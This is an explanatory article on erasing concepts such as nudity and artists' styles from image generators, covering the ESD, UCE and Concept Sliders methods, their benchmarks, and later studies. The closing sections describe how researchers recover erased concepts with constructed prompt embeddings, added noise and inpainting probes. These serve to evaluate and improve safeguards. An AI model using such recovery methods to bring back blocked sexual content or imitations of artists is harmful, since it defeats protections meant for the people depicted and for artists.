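# Erasing concepts from image and language models: the work of Rohit Gandikota, David Bau and colleagues

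## What is concept erasure, and why did Bau's group take it up?

Concept erasure means changing a trained AI model so that it no longer produces a chosen concept but keeps its other abilities. A concept is anything nameable that a model can depict or discuss, such as churches, a particular painter's style, or virology. Erasure changes the model's weights, the millions or billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that determine how the model responds to an input. Anyone who downloads an erased model therefore gets the edit too, and there is no separate filter to switch off.

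*Erasing Concepts from Diffusion Models* (2023) introduced one of the first methods for erasing concepts from image generators. Rohit Gandikota and Joanna Materzyńska contributed equally to the paper, which they wrote with Jaden Fiotto-Kaufman and David Bau. Materzyńska worked at MIT and the other three at Northeastern University in Boston, where Bau runs a research laboratory. Their method, Erased Stable Diffusion (ESD), needs only the name of the concept and a short run of extra training. Bau's group followed it with Unified Concept Editing and Concept Sliders, also for image models, and with Erasure of Language Memory, which applies the idea to text.

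Two complaints about image generators prompted the 2023 paper. One was that they can produce sexual images. On the project's web page, Gandikota and colleagues cite deepfake pornography and the questions of consent and harassment it raises, and the problem has persisted. Huo (2026), in *Class action suit against AI makers over deepfake child sexual abuse material*, reported that new plaintiffs had joined a suit against SpaceXAI, Elon Musk's AI company, and Stability AI, the company behind the image generator Stable Diffusion. The plaintiffs allege that people used the companies' tools to make sexually explicit images of them as children.

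The other complaint was that people used the models to imitate living artists. Users of Stable Diffusion had found that a prompt as simple as "art in the style of" followed by an artist's name often produced an imitation, and Gandikota and colleagues worried that such imitations could devalue the originals. Both complaints are harder to deal with when the developer publishes the model's weights, as Stability AI did. A company that runs a model on its own servers can inspect every request, but it can't control how people run a model once the weights are public. The group therefore also wanted to produce a model whose weights would be safe to release.

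By then, the artists Sarah Andersen, Kelly McKernan and Karla Ortiz had sued Stability AI and other companies (*Andersen et al v. Stability AI Ltd. et al*, 2023). McKernan's style is one of those that Gandikota and colleagues chose to erase in their experiments. ChatGPT Is Eating the World (2026), a blog that follows AI litigation, calls the case the first copyright suit against generative AI companies, and one of the slower ones. The courts had not ruled when the ESD paper appeared, and the central question is still open. On September 28, 2026, Judge William Orrick postponed the hearing on class certification and summary judgment to September 29, 2027, and he has set no trial date, according to PayAuthors' *Judge Orrick pushes the class certification and summary judgment hearing* (2026). Copyright claims remain against Stability AI, Midjourney, DeviantArt and Runway, and Midjourney also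 faces claims under the Lanham Act, the federal trademark law. The photo agency Getty Images is separately suing Stability AI for allegedly copying more than 12 million photographs. A judge let most of that suit go forward in April 2026, as Bloomberg Law reported in *Getty’s AI Copyright Suit Survives Stability’s Bid for Dismissal* (2026).

### How a diffusion model makes an image

Stable Diffusion is a diffusion model: it starts from random noise and removes predicted noise step by step until an image remains. To train such a model, developers take a captioned picture, mix in a known amount of random noise, and have the network predict that noise. The network receives the noisy picture zₜ, the caption c and a number t that gives the noise level. Training adjusts the weights to make the average squared error small:

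loss = average of ‖ε − ε(zₜ, c, t)‖²

Here ε is the noise that the developers added, and ε(zₜ, c, t) is the network's prediction of it. To generate an image, the program starts with pure noise. The network predicts the noise in it given the user's prompt, and the program subtracts some of the predicted noise. These two steps repeat, typically about 50 times.

Stable Diffusion does all this on a compressed version of the image called the latent, which is the z in the formula. A 512 by 512 color image becomes a 64 by 64 grid with four numbers at each point, 48 times fewer numbers. The system has three parts: a text encoder that turns the prompt into vectors, a network called a U-Net that predicts the noise (the part ESD edits), and a decoder that expands the finished latent into pixels.

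A model that samples in this plain way tends to follow its prompt rather loosely. Classifier-free guidance, which Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced, strengthens the prompt's effect. At each step the network predicts the noise twice, once with the prompt and once without, and the program amplifies the difference:

ε̃ = ε(zₜ, t) + α [ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, t)]

The term in brackets is what the prompt contributes. With α = 1 the formula gives back the ordinary prediction with the prompt, and with α above 1 it overshoots. In their nudity tests Gandikota and colleagues used α = 7.5, which works out to 7.5 times the prediction with the prompt minus 6.5 times the prediction without it. The network has to be able to work with no prompt at all, so the developers left out the text for 10% of the examples in the later stages of training, as CompVis' *Stable Diffusion v1-3 Model Card* records. (CompVis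 is the university research group that published the first version of the model.)

Most concept erasure in image models is based on that bracketed difference. When Gandikota and colleagues multiplied the difference by ten and decoded it into a picture, the picture showed styles and visual features of the named concept. Subtracting the difference where guidance would add it moves the picture away from the concept. A program can do this each time it makes an image. ESD does it during training, so the change is built into the finished weights.

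The words enter the network through cross-attention layers. In each layer, one weight matrix converts every word's vector into a key and another converts it into a value. The layer also computes a query for each location in the unfinished picture. The better a location's query matches a word's key, the more of that word's value the layer adds there. Self-attention layers do similar arithmetic between locations in the picture, without using the words.

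Gandikota and colleagues show the difference between cross-attention and self-attention layers with two similar pictures of a car, only one of which had the word "car" in its prompt. The cross-attention layers contributed to the car only in that picture, while the self-attention layers contributed to its features in both. Editing cross-attention therefore mostly changes the effect of a word in the prompt, which suits erasing a style requested by an artist's name. Nudity often appears in pictures whose prompts never mention it, so erasing it requires editing the other layers.

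### The alternatives in 2023

Developers already had ways to block unwanted images, and the case for erasure rests on the flaws in each. The most thorough was to filter the training data and train again. Stability AI did this for Stable Diffusion 2.0, released in November 2022. It started from LAION-5B, a public collection of about five billion captioned images, and filtered it with a classifier that scores how likely each image is to be unsafe. The *Stable Diffusion v2 Model Card* gives the cut-off as a score of 0.1, which the company describes as conservative.

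The first objection to retraining from scratch was the amount of computing it takes, and no developer is going to do it every time someone finds another concept that the model should not have. Gandikota and colleagues put the figure at 150,000 GPU-hours (one GPU-hour is one graphics processor running for an hour). That seems to be a slip that weakens their own argument, because they cite the model card for version 1, where 150,000 is correct, and Stability AI lists 200,000 for version 2. ESD, by comparison, takes a thousand small training steps.

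Retraining on images filtered to exclude nudity was also only partly effective. Gandikota and colleagues ran both versions on the 4,703 prompts of the Inappropriate Image Prompts (I2P) benchmark and counted the images in which an automatic detector found exposed body parts. Version 1.4 produced 796 (about 17%) and version 2.0 produced 417 (about 9%). Many of the prompts do not ask for nudity, so the test measures what users might see without seeking it, rather than what a determined user could get. Filtering cannot explain the whole drop, because version 2.0 also had a different text encoder.

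The new version had side effects that are hard to trace to any one decision. Fortune (2022) found its pictures noticeably better, while Gandikota and colleagues cite users who thought the filtering had hurt quality. Fortune also reported that users could no longer ask for images in the style of specific artists. The Decoder gives the example of Greg Rutkowski, a game artist whose name users had often added to prompts but which no longer worked. Emad Mostaque, then the head of Stability AI, denied that the company had restricted artists' names on purpose. The change of text encoder may explain the loss. Either way, a developer who wanted to remove one particular style would have learned little from the episode about how to do it.

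It was cheaper to leave the model unchanged and check its images. The first release of Stable Diffusion included a filter that blocked images a classifier labeled explicit. But the filter was separate from the model and its code was public, so users could remove it. Gandikota and colleagues cite an August 2022 tutorial on how to do so "in 5 seconds".

The remaining option was to steer the model while it generates. Safe Latent Diffusion, by Patrick Schramowski and colleagues, uses the guidance arithmetic in reverse to push the predicted noise away from a list of unwanted concepts such as violence, nudity and drug use. Many users did something similar by hand with negative prompts, which name what the picture should not contain. Gandikota and colleagues did not dispute that steering works, and they used Safe Latent Diffusion as a main point of comparison for ESD. They objected that it has the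 same weakness as the output filter. The steering happens in the program that runs the model and leaves the weights unchanged, so a user who has the weights can avoid it by running them with a different program.

Artists could already cloak their pictures, which means adding small changes before posting them online so that a model trained on them learns the wrong style. Cloaking can protect new work, but it doesn't stop a published model from imitating a style it has already learned, and it leaves the effort to the artist. Gandikota and colleagues were asking what the model's maker could do.

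### Erasing a concept and unlearning an example

Concept erasure differs from machine unlearning, an older line of research that grew out of worries about privacy and copyright. The goal of unlearning is to make a model behave as if particular training items, such as one person's photographs, had never been in the data. This requires someone to identify those items. Gandikota and colleagues argue that nobody can do this for nudity or a painter's style, because the model may have learned the concept from a large and unknown share of its training images. For the contemporary artists they studied, the group saw no direct copies of particular works, but the model had clearly captured the artists' styles, so deleting a memorized picture would not have helped them much.

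This difference affects how researchers judge success. They can, at least in principle, compare an unlearned model with the same model retrained without the items, but erasure has no such reference model. The nearest thing is a model trained on filtered data, and Stable Diffusion 2.0 shows that such a model may still produce the concept. Researchers therefore have to judge an erased model by testing it, and how reliably they can do so depends on how good their tests are.

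### From editing to erasing

Bau had already worked on changing one thing in a trained network while leaving the rest alone. In 2020 he and colleagues showed how to rewrite a rule inside a generative adversarial network, an earlier kind of image generator, by copying and pasting part of a picture. With Sheng-Yu Wang and Jun-Yan Zhu he later made such edits from a few sketches, and then by warping shapes. In 2022 Kevin Meng, Bau and others extended this kind of editing to language models. Given a single statement of a fact, their method altered particular layers so that the model would reproduce the new fact in place of the old. These methods all added or replaced something, whereas ESD was designed to remove a concept given only its name. Gandikota and colleagues list as concurrent work a paper on "ablating" concepts by Nupur Kumari and colleagues, including Wang and Zhu.

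### The claim of permanence

Unlike filters and steering, erasure was supposed to last. In the abstract of their 2023 paper, Gandikota and colleagues wrote that their approach removes concepts permanently, "so it cannot be circumvented even if a user has access to model weights". They kept this sentence in the version published at the International Conference on Computer Vision that October. They were more careful in the introduction, where they wrote that erasure "cannot be easily circumvented", and on the project page, where they called it "not easy to circumvent".

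The careful claim is about effort, and it seems plausible because an edit to the weights has no off switch like the one in the 2022 tutorial. The claim in the abstract rules out every method of getting the concept back, including methods nobody had thought of yet, so a single working recovery would refute it. The paper's experiments could not establish that much. Gandikota and colleagues tested their edited models with ordinary prompts, including some that paraphrased the concept or never named it, but they did not have anyone try to restore the concept by working on the weights. They write of removing a concept from the model's parameters, but their project page describes an image generator that "directly avoids" it, and a model could avoid a concept while still holding everything it needs to draw it.

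## How do the group's methods change what an image model produces?

ESD and UCE overwrite some of an image model's weights. ESD does this through a short run of training, and UCE does it by solving an equation. Concept Sliders adds a small, adjustable set of extra weights and leaves the original weights unchanged. All three methods can work from a few words, without new images.

### Erased Stable Diffusion

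ESD starts from a formula for how often the edited model should produce each picture. Let P(x) be the probability that the original model produces picture x, and P(c | x) the probability that picture x shows the concept c. The edited model should then follow

P_new(x) ∝ P(x) / P(c | x)^η

A picture that plainly shows the concept has a high P(c | x), so the division makes that picture rarer. η (eta) sets how much rarer.

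Nobody can easily compute these probabilities for a whole picture, but a diffusion model only needs their gradients, the directions in which small changes to the picture raise its probability fastest. Bayes' rule turns P(c | x) into P(x | c)P(c) / P(x). After taking logarithms and gradients, P(c) drops out because it does not depend on the picture, which leaves

∇log P(x) − η [∇log P(x | c) − ∇log P(x)]

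A noise prediction is an estimate of such a gradient, up to a negative factor that depends on the noise level. Gandikota and colleagues could therefore put noise predictions in place of the gradients:

target = ε(zₜ, t) − η [ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, t)]

The bracketed term is the same difference that guidance amplifies, but here it is subtracted. Suppose the original model predicts 0.2 at one point of the latent without a prompt and 0.5 with the concept as its prompt. With η = 1, the training target is 0.2 − (0.5 − 0.2) = −0.1. After training, the concept therefore lowers the prediction by 0.3 instead of raising it by 0.3. Guidance magnifies this change, so at a guidance strength of 7.5 the original model's prediction becomes 2.45 and the edited model's becomes −2.05, if the prediction without a prompt stays at 0.2.

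Training uses two copies of the network, one frozen and one editable. The editable copy partly denoises random noise with the concept as its prompt. The frozen copy predicts the noise in the result twice, with and without the concept, and the program combines the two predictions into a target. The program then adjusts the editable copy to bring its prediction for the concept closer to that target. Training takes a thousand steps, each using a single example, and needs no data beyond what the frozen model has already learned about the concept.

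Training uses only the concept itself as the prompt, so the effect on other prompts depends on which weights are trained. ESD-x changes only the cross-attention layers. When Gandikota and colleagues used it to erase Van Gogh, his style disappeared mainly from pictures whose prompts named him. ESD-u changes all the other layers, and it also removed aspects of Van Gogh's style from pictures in other artists' styles. This broader effect is a drawback when erasing one painter's style, but it is useful when erasing nudity.

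Gandikota and colleagues trained ESD-u with η = 1 on the single word "nudity" and ran the I2P prompts. The number of images with exposed body parts fell by 83%, from 796 to 134, well below the 417 from Stable Diffusion 2.0. On the benchmark's sexual prompts, a broader pair of classifiers flagged 35% of the original model's images, 16% of ESD-u's and 14% of those from Safe Latent Diffusion at its medium setting. Safe Latent Diffusion reached 6% at its maximum setting, while ESD-u reached 8% even at η = 10. ESD's clearest advantage over steering was therefore that it changes the model's weights. The choice of layers also mattered, since at η = 3 the classifiers flagged 12% of images with ESD-u and 23% with ESD-x.

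To test style erasure, the group showed 13 people sets of five real works by an artist plus a sixth image, and asked them to rate from 1 to 5 how confident they were that the same artist had made the sixth. Real works by the artist averaged 3.85. Stable Diffusion's imitations averaged 3.21, slightly above real works by a similar human artist (3.16). After erasure with ESD-x, the imitations averaged 1.12, compared with 2.00 for Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.22 for negative prompts. The study was small and covered only four artists and one manga series, but the gaps between ESD-x and the other two methods are much larger than the margins of error.

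A rating of 1.12 is close to the lowest possible, and far below what participants gave to a similar artist's work. This may be because the training target lies beyond the model's prediction without a prompt, so the edited model moves away from the style instead of falling back on a generic picture. Participants also rated imitations of artists whose styles the group had not erased. These averaged 2.92 with ESD-x, 2.50 with Safe Latent Diffusion and 2.44 with negative prompts, so ESD-x did the least damage to other styles, though it did some.

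Whole objects were harder to erase. Gandikota and colleagues made ten ESD-u models, each with one class of object erased, and had an image classifier label 500 pictures of each class. On average, the classifier recognized the erased object in 12.6% of pictures, down from 78.2%. But recognition of the other nine classes also fell, from 78.2% to 63.2%. This damage to concepts that were not meant to be erased is called interference. Results varied widely between objects. Erasing "French horn" cut its recognition from 99.6% to 0.4%, but also cut recognition of the other objects from 75.8% to 49.4%. Erasing "church" mostly failed, with recognition falling only from 73.8% to 54.2%, because the model dropped the crosses but still drew the building.

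Erasing one name for a thing also partly erases the thing under its other names. The group used ESD-x to erase five paraphrases of the Eiffel Tower, such as "Parisian Iron Lady", each from a separate copy of the model, and then prompted each copy with the tower's usual name. The tower appeared in 79 of 100 images from the original model and in an average of 38 from the edited models.

A larger η erases more and interferes more. The group measured both effects with ESD-u models trained to erase nudity:

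| η | Reduction in nude images | Loss of accuracy on ordinary objects |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 83% | 7% |
| 3 | 88% | 14% |
| 10 | 92% | 34% |

Raising η from 1 to 10 removes about half of the remaining nudity but causes almost five times as much damage elsewhere. Gandikota and colleagues left the choice of η to the user.

### Unified Concept Editing

ESD needs a new training run for each concept, and the runs can damage one another's results. Gandikota, Orgad and colleagues (2023) avoided training in *Unified Concept Editing in Diffusion Models*. Their method, UCE, edits only the key and value matrices of the cross-attention layers. These matrices are linear, so an exact formula gives the best edit.

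The user supplies a list of concepts to edit and a list to preserve. Each edited concept has a text vector cᵢ and a new output vᵢ* that the matrix should give for it. UCE looks for the matrix W that minimizes

Σ_edit ‖W cᵢ − vᵢ*‖² + Σ_preserve ‖W cⱼ − W_old cⱼ‖²

The first sum is small when the edited concepts give their new outputs, and the second when the preserved concepts give their old ones. Setting the derivative to zero yields the solution:

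W = (Σ_edit vᵢ* cᵢᵀ + Σ_preserve W_old cⱼ cⱼᵀ) (Σ_edit cᵢ cᵢᵀ + Σ_preserve cⱼ cⱼᵀ)⁻¹

The inverse exists only if the listed vectors together span the text space, so the group also adds one vector along each axis to the preserve list. The whole edit takes less than a minute.

The new output vᵢ* determines what the edit does. To erase an artist, UCE gives the artist's name the output that the old matrix gave for a neutral word, so "Kelly McKernan" acts like "art". To moderate nudity, it uses the output for an empty prompt. To debias a profession, it adds amounts of attributes such as "male" and "female" to the profession's own vector. Nobody knows the right amounts in advance, so the program generates test images, counts the attributes with a classifier and adjusts the amounts. Once a profession is within five percentage points of the desired ratio, the program moves it to the preserve list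 so later edits do not disturb it.

A toy case with two dimensions, invented here as an illustration, makes the formula concrete. Let the old matrix be the identity, which returns every input unchanged. Erase the concept (1,0) by sending it to (0,1), and preserve (1,1). Leaving out the extra vectors along the axes, the formula gives

W = [1 1; 2 1] · [2 1; 1 1]⁻¹ = [0 1; 1 0]

where a semicolon separates the rows. This matrix swaps the two axes. It meets both demands exactly, since (1,0) now gives (0,1) and (1,1) still gives (1,1). But the input (0,1), which was on neither list, now gives (1,0), the very output that the edit was meant to erase. The edit has changed which input leads to the erased output, and the output is still available. Whether real models behave like this is a question for experiments on recovering erased concepts.

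UCE did better than ESD-u on the same ten object classes. The classifier recognized the erased object in 2.6% of pictures. It recognized the other objects in 79.8%, slightly more than before the edit, even though Gandikota and colleagues had put no other objects on the preserve list. Recognition of churches fell to 8.4%. When all ten classes were erased at once, the classifier recognized them in an average of 4.0% of pictures.

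The group then erased growing numbers of artists from a list of 1,000 and preserved the rest. They used CLIP, a model that scores how well a picture fits a text, to compare pictures of everyday scenes with their captions. The original model scored 31.32. The score fell to 31.22 with 50 artists erased, 30.08 with 100 and 21.06 with 500, by which point image quality had collapsed. For artists, these results support about one hundred edits that preserve quality, fewer than the "hundreds" Gandikota and colleagues mention in their introduction. One reason for this limit is that the preserve list shrinks as the erase list grows. In another test, the group erased only ten artists and had to preserve at least 500 others to keep the remaining styles nearly intact.

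UCE was less effective than ESD-u against nudity, as one would expect of a method that edits only cross-attention. It cut the number of nude images by 49%, compared with 64% for ESD-u. The ESD paper had reported 83% for ESD-u with the same prompts and detector, and the UCE paper does not explain the difference. ESD-u's two results are 19 percentage points apart, more than the 15 points between ESD-u and UCE in the later test, so small differences between methods on this benchmark mean little. UCE changed ordinary pictures less than ESD-u did. On LPIPS, which measures how different two pictures look, UCE's edited model scored 0.12 against the original, and ESD-u's scored 0.23.

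Debiasing reduced the average deviation from an equal split between men and women across 35 professions from 0.67 to 0.22, on a scale where 1 means a single gender. That is roughly a change from an 83–17 split to a 61–39 split. But some professions that started out balanced became less so, such as counselor, which went from 0.06 to 0.40. The group judged racial diversity only by eye, because they did not trust a classifier to label race. A single model with all three kinds of edit performed about as well as separate models, with a deviation of 0.27 and a 58% reduction in nudity.

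### Concept Sliders

Gandikota, Materzyńska and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Sliders*, turned the same arithmetic to a different purpose. Artists often want to adjust something by degrees, such as a person's age, and changing the prompt tends to change the whole picture. A slider raises one attribute, c₊, and lowers its opposite, c₋, in pictures of a target concept c:

target = ε(zₜ, c, t) + η [ε(zₜ, c₊, t) − ε(zₜ, c₋, t)]

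For an age slider, c could be "person", c₊ "old person" and c₋ "young person". If the three predictions at some point are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.1 and η is 1, the target is 0.2 + (0.5 − 0.1) = 0.6. Unlike ESD, which pushes the model away from a concept, a slider pushes it from one end of a scale toward the other. The group later adapted this formula to text.

A single pair of prompts can carry unwanted associations, so that making people older also changes their race or gender. Gandikota and colleagues therefore write several versions of the pair, for example with a different race named in each. For each version, they compute the difference between the model's predictions for the two prompts, and then they add up these differences. Whatever the two prompts share tends to cancel, which leaves the difference in age. Sliders can also learn from pairs of pictures when an attribute, such as the shape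 of an eyebrow, is hard to put into words.

The strength is adjustable because a slider is a LoRA, a low-rank adapter. Training leaves the original weight matrix W₀ fixed and learns two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is the change:

W = W₀ + s · BA

For a matrix of 1,000 by 1,000 numbers and a rank of 4, B and A together hold 8,000 numbers instead of a million. The user chooses the scale s when generating an image. A larger s strengthens the effect, a negative s reverses it, and s = 0 restores the original model. Making an ESD edit stronger requires training again with a larger η. The group combined up to 50 sliders in one picture.

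The group mainly compared the sliders with Prompt-to-Prompt, which edits a picture by changing its prompt and reusing its attention patterns. Across 2,500 images of people made older, the sliders raised the CLIP score for the desired description by 3.93, compared with 1.10 for Prompt-to-Prompt. They also altered the pictures less (an LPIPS of 0.06 against 0.15) and changed the person's race or gender in 10% of images instead of 33%. Without the extra prompt pairs, the sliders changed race or gender in 36% of images, so the pairs account for most of the advantage. The LPIPS is low partly because the group switches a slider on only after the unmodified model has laid out the picture in the first steps.

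A slider controls a concept without changing the base model. Anyone who has the slider can turn it down or delete it, so a "less nudity" slider would protect a distributed model no better than a removable filter. A developer could merge the slider into the model's weights, and Tingrui Zhou, who co-wrote the sliders paper, had already built a LoRA version of ESD. But the group presented and tested sliders as a tool for artists.

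### How papers of 2026 rate ESD and UCE

ESD and UCE are now standard baselines, and newer methods usually beat them. In *Closed-Form Concept Erasure via Double Projections*, a paper for the 2026 computer vision conference CVPR, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues repeated the ten-object test on Stable Diffusion 1.4. ESD reduced recognition of the erased object from 85.9% to 7.2%, and UCE reduced it to 7.8%. Recognition of the other objects fell by 19.5 points with ESD and 6.7 points with UCE. The new method reduced recognition of the erased object to 0.8%, while recognition of the others fell by 2.4 points. On the same graphics card, ESD took about 11 minutes and UCE about 7 seconds.

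Results for individual classes differed greatly from those in the group's own tests. After ESD, churches were recognized in 4.0% of pictures, compared with 54.2% in the ESD paper. After UCE, golf balls were recognized in 56% of pictures, compared with 0.8% in the UCE paper. Zhang and colleagues counted lookalike classes, such as cassette players and tape players, as the same, but this is unlikely to explain the difference for golf balls.

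They trace UCE's interference to its objective. Least squares minimizes the total error, so the solution can increase the error on a preserved concept to reduce the error on an erased one, especially when their text vectors overlap. In the toy case, adding (0,1) to the preserve list makes it impossible to meet all three requirements. The least-squares compromise maps the erased input (1,0) to (⅓, ⅔) and the preserved input (1,1) to (⅔, 1⅓). Zhang and colleagues instead allow only changes that have no effect on the preserved vectors. That rule would forbid any edit in the toy case, but a real text space has hundreds of dimensions, so an edit is usually possible.

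*TILDE* (George, Murata and colleagues, 2026) tested more kinds of concept on Stable Diffusion 1.5, with a vision-language model as the judge. The table shows its scores for removing the target ("forgotten") and for still drawing similar things ("related kept"), such as Impressionist pictures after Van Gogh is removed.

| Method | Objects: forgotten | Objects: related kept | Characters: forgotten | Characters: related kept | Styles: forgotten | Styles: related kept |
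|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ESD-u | 74% | 58% | 97% | 36% | 55% | 81% |
| ESD-x | 77% | 58% | 98% | 23% | 70% | 71% |
| UCE | 62% | 87% | 92% | 57% | 29% | 93% |
| TILDE | 97% | 72% | 99% | 64% | 88% | 76% |

Both teams found that UCE damages similar concepts less than ESD does. Zhang and colleagues found UCE better than ESD at removing artists' styles, but George and colleagues found it much worse, with a score of only 29%. The two teams tested different styles, judged the results differently, and were each promoting a method of their own. The table also casts some doubt on the group's 2023 advice about layers, because ESD-x, which was supposed to be the narrow edit, did more damage than ESD-u to related characters and styles.

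### Newer image models

The original experiments used Stable Diffusion 1.4, except those on sliders, which mostly used the larger Stable Diffusion XL. Newer generators such as FLUX and Stable Diffusion 3 replace the U-Net with a transformer and use flow matching, in which the network predicts a direction of travel from noise to picture instead of the noise itself. *EraseAnything* (2025), which presents an erasure method for these newer models, reports that older techniques transfer to them poorly.

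UCE has carried over best because it needs only a linear layer that processes the prompt. *Concept Removal for Frontier Image Generative Models* (2026) includes it as a baseline for that reason, and *Empty SPACE* (2026) builds on its formula by repeating the update to produce a matrix of mostly zeros. Zhang and colleagues applied UCE to FLUX by editing the embedding layers instead of the attention layers. Average recognition of the erased object fell from 90.6% to 23.9%, while recognition of other objects fell by only 2.2 points. UCE erased five objects completely but nearly failed on some others, with golf balls still recognizable in 76% of pictures and gas pumps in 73%.

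The open-source library diffengine includes a version of ESD for Stable Diffusion XL. Zhang and colleagues left ESD out of their FLUX tests as incompatible because it works on predicted noise. That may be too strict, since sliders rely on the same kind of difference between predictions and can still be trained for FLUX with the group's code, as copied by ecosyste.ms. The group calls this feature experimental. In *SliderSpace*, Gandikota, Wu and colleagues (2025) later found sliders automatically by breaking down what a model can draw, and the group has released a set of these for FLUX.

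## Is an erased concept gone from an image model?

In *Circumventing Concept Erasure Methods For Text-to-Image Generative Models* (2023), Pham, Marshall and colleagues recovered concepts erased by each of the seven methods they tested, including ESD and UCE. They did this without changing the erased models' weights, by replacing the concept's name with specially constructed inputs. On the ten object classes from the ESD paper, a classifier recognized the erased object in 0.2% of ESD's pictures when the prompt named it, and in 60.1% with the new inputs. For UCE, the figures were 2.9% and 59.4%. The classifier recognized the object in 77.9% of the original model's pictures. The constructed inputs also brought back artists' styles, celebrities' faces and nudity.

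Two of the seven methods, negative prompts and Safe Latent Diffusion, do not change the weights, so a model that uses them still holds the concept. Recovery with these two methods reached 76.2% and 79.5%, about as high as the original model's score. ESD and UCE fall 16 to 20 points short of that, either because they destroyed something or because they made the concept harder to reach. Recovery also varied by object. With ESD, churches came back in 87.4% of pictures and golf balls in only 28.6%. All seven methods let some objects come back, but churches and springer spaniels never did with the Forget-Me-Not method.

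This refuted the claim in the ESD abstract that the method removes concepts permanently. Pham and colleagues suspected that the methods only filter the input, and that developers had missed this because they tested their models only with the concept's name and similar prompts. In their account, the concept stays in the model, "remapped to new embeddings", much as in the toy example of UCE.

### Avoidance and removal

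Gandikota and Bau later wrote a paper with Pham, Niv Cohen and Chinmay Hegde, who had worked on the 2023 critique. *When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025), written for the machine learning conference NeurIPS, points out that the usual test can't distinguish a model that has lost the ability to draw dogs from one that just no longer draws them in response to the word "dog". In both cases the model can respond with a coherent picture of something else, which looks like successful erasure, because a diffusion model draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is a random string of letters.

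Lu and colleagues call these two possibilities guidance-based avoidance and destruction-based removal. In avoidance, the edit changes where the prompt steers the picture, but the model can still draw the concept. In removal, the edit makes pictures of the concept less likely whatever the prompt. The prompt still steers toward the concept, but the model can no longer draw it and produces something similar instead. Avoidance changes the difference between the noise predictions with and without the prompt, ε(zₜ, c, t) − ε(zₜ, t), and removal also changes the unprompted prediction ε(zₜ, t).

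ESD's formula describes removal, but its training target applies only to the prediction with the concept as the prompt. No term in the loss trains the unprompted prediction. A model can meet the target perfectly by avoiding churches whenever the prompt contains "church", while still being able to generate them in every other way. Such avoidance is even more likely with UCE and ESD-x, which edit only cross-attention. ESD-u edits the other layers, so it may weaken the concept itself as a side effect.

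This argument is limited because gradient ascent, the clearest candidate for a method that removes a concept, also uses prompts. It trains on pictures of the concept with the usual loss reversed, so the model gets worse at predicting the noise in them. The important difference is probably that ESD's loss reaches zero once the model matches its target, while gradient ascent has no target and keeps damaging the model for as long as it runs.

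### What the probes found

Lu and colleagues tested seven methods on ten objects, such as parachutes and French horns, and three styles (Van Gogh, Picasso and Andy Warhol). They generated over 100,000 images. The methods were gradient ascent, the three from Bau's group, Task Vector, RECE and STEREO. Task Vector trains a copy of the model to draw the concept more often, then moves the original weights in the opposite direction. RECE repeats edits like UCE's to block inputs that still produce the concept, and STEREO searches for such inputs and trains the model against them.

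The table shows how often a classifier recognized the erased object under four conditions, and how often it recognized unrelated concepts.

| Method | Concept named | Other inputs | Picture begun by original model | Added randomness | Unrelated concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UCE | 4.4% | 71.2% | 62.1% | 21.9% | 75.0% |
| ESD-x | 3.6% | 65.9% | 54.8% | 30.7% | 71.3% |
| ESD-u | 1.0% | 31.8% | 36.9% | 27.7% | 70.4% |
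| RECE | 4.0% | 58.2% | 45.4% | 13.0% | 71.7% |
| Task Vector | 2.2% | 6.2% | 6.1% | 11.0% | 60.4% |
| STEREO | 0.0% | 6.3% | 21.2% | 1.1% | 52.8% |
| Gradient ascent | 0.6% | 0.6% | 3.2% | 2.7% | 52.2% |

All seven methods appear to succeed when the prompt is the concept's name. The "other inputs" are of the kind that Pham and colleagues used, and they reveal differences between the methods, much as expected from the argument about ESD's target. However, a different kind of adversarial input recovered the object from RECE in only 7.2% of pictures, so a developer who ran only that test would have greatly overestimated how thorough RECE is.

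Other probes supply visual context. In one, the original model runs the first steps of generating a picture and the erased model runs the rest. An attacker has no use for this, since anyone with the original model can use that instead, but the probe exposes weaknesses that the text-based ones miss. STEREO produced the erased object in 3.2% of pictures when the original model ran a tenth of the steps, and in 21.2% when it ran a fifth, as in the table. Another probe hides the middle of a finished picture and has the erased model fill the gap. Task Vector withstood the constructed inputs well but still filled in a recognizable *Starry Night*.

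The third kind of probe adds extra noise at every step of generation. If an edit only diverts generation away from the concept, the noise should sometimes lead back to it. In some cases this recovered a church where both kinds of constructed input had failed. The conference version of the paper adds a probe that steers generation with a small classifier trained to detect the concept. This probe found traces of the concept even in models where other probes had failed.

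Lu and colleagues also tracked how the models' images changed as they gradually strengthened the erasure. Gradient ascent and Task Vector tended to produce a consistent substitute, as one would expect if the prompt still guided the model toward the concept. The two versions of ESD produced more varied images, closer to those the model generates with no prompt. This is the weakest of the tests because, as Lu and colleagues acknowledge, avoidance can also produce a consistent substitute.

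Lu and colleagues conclude that most existing methods rely on avoidance. The evidence is consistent across the probes for UCE and ESD-x, but more mixed for ESD-u. The ESD-u results may depend on how long the model was trained. Lu and colleagues ran ESD for 200 steps, a fifth as many as in the 2023 paper, though it already passed the ordinary test by then.

### Could a probe supply the concept itself?

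Recovering an erased concept shows that the model kept it, unless the probe itself supplied the concept. Pham and colleagues used example pictures of each concept to construct their inputs, so the inputs might carry some of the missing information. *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025) raises the same objection to tests of language models and proposes that tests inject as little information as possible.

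Pham and colleagues had anticipated the problem and ran two controls. In the first, they tried their technique on concepts that Stable Diffusion 1.4's training data covered well and on others that it probably lacked. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving one digit out of the training data for one of the models. In both controls, the technique worked significantly worse for what the model had not seen.

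The controls rule out the simplest version of the objection, that the technique can make any model draw anything, but they do not show how much the technique contributes in a particular case. A model that has completely lost the concept of a golf ball can still draw tennis balls, golf clubs and lawns, and the right input might make it combine such elements into a golf ball. The ideal comparison would be a copy of Stable Diffusion trained on everything except golf balls, but training it would cost about as much as training the original.

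The 2025 study's comparison of methods partly addresses this gap. The same kind of input recovered the object in 71.2% of pictures from the model erased with UCE, and in 0.6% from the one erased with gradient ascent. If the input supplied the concept, it should have worked on both. Gradient ascent did damage the model generally, but the classifier still recognized unrelated concepts in 52.2% of its pictures, so general damage cannot explain a figure as low as 0.6%.

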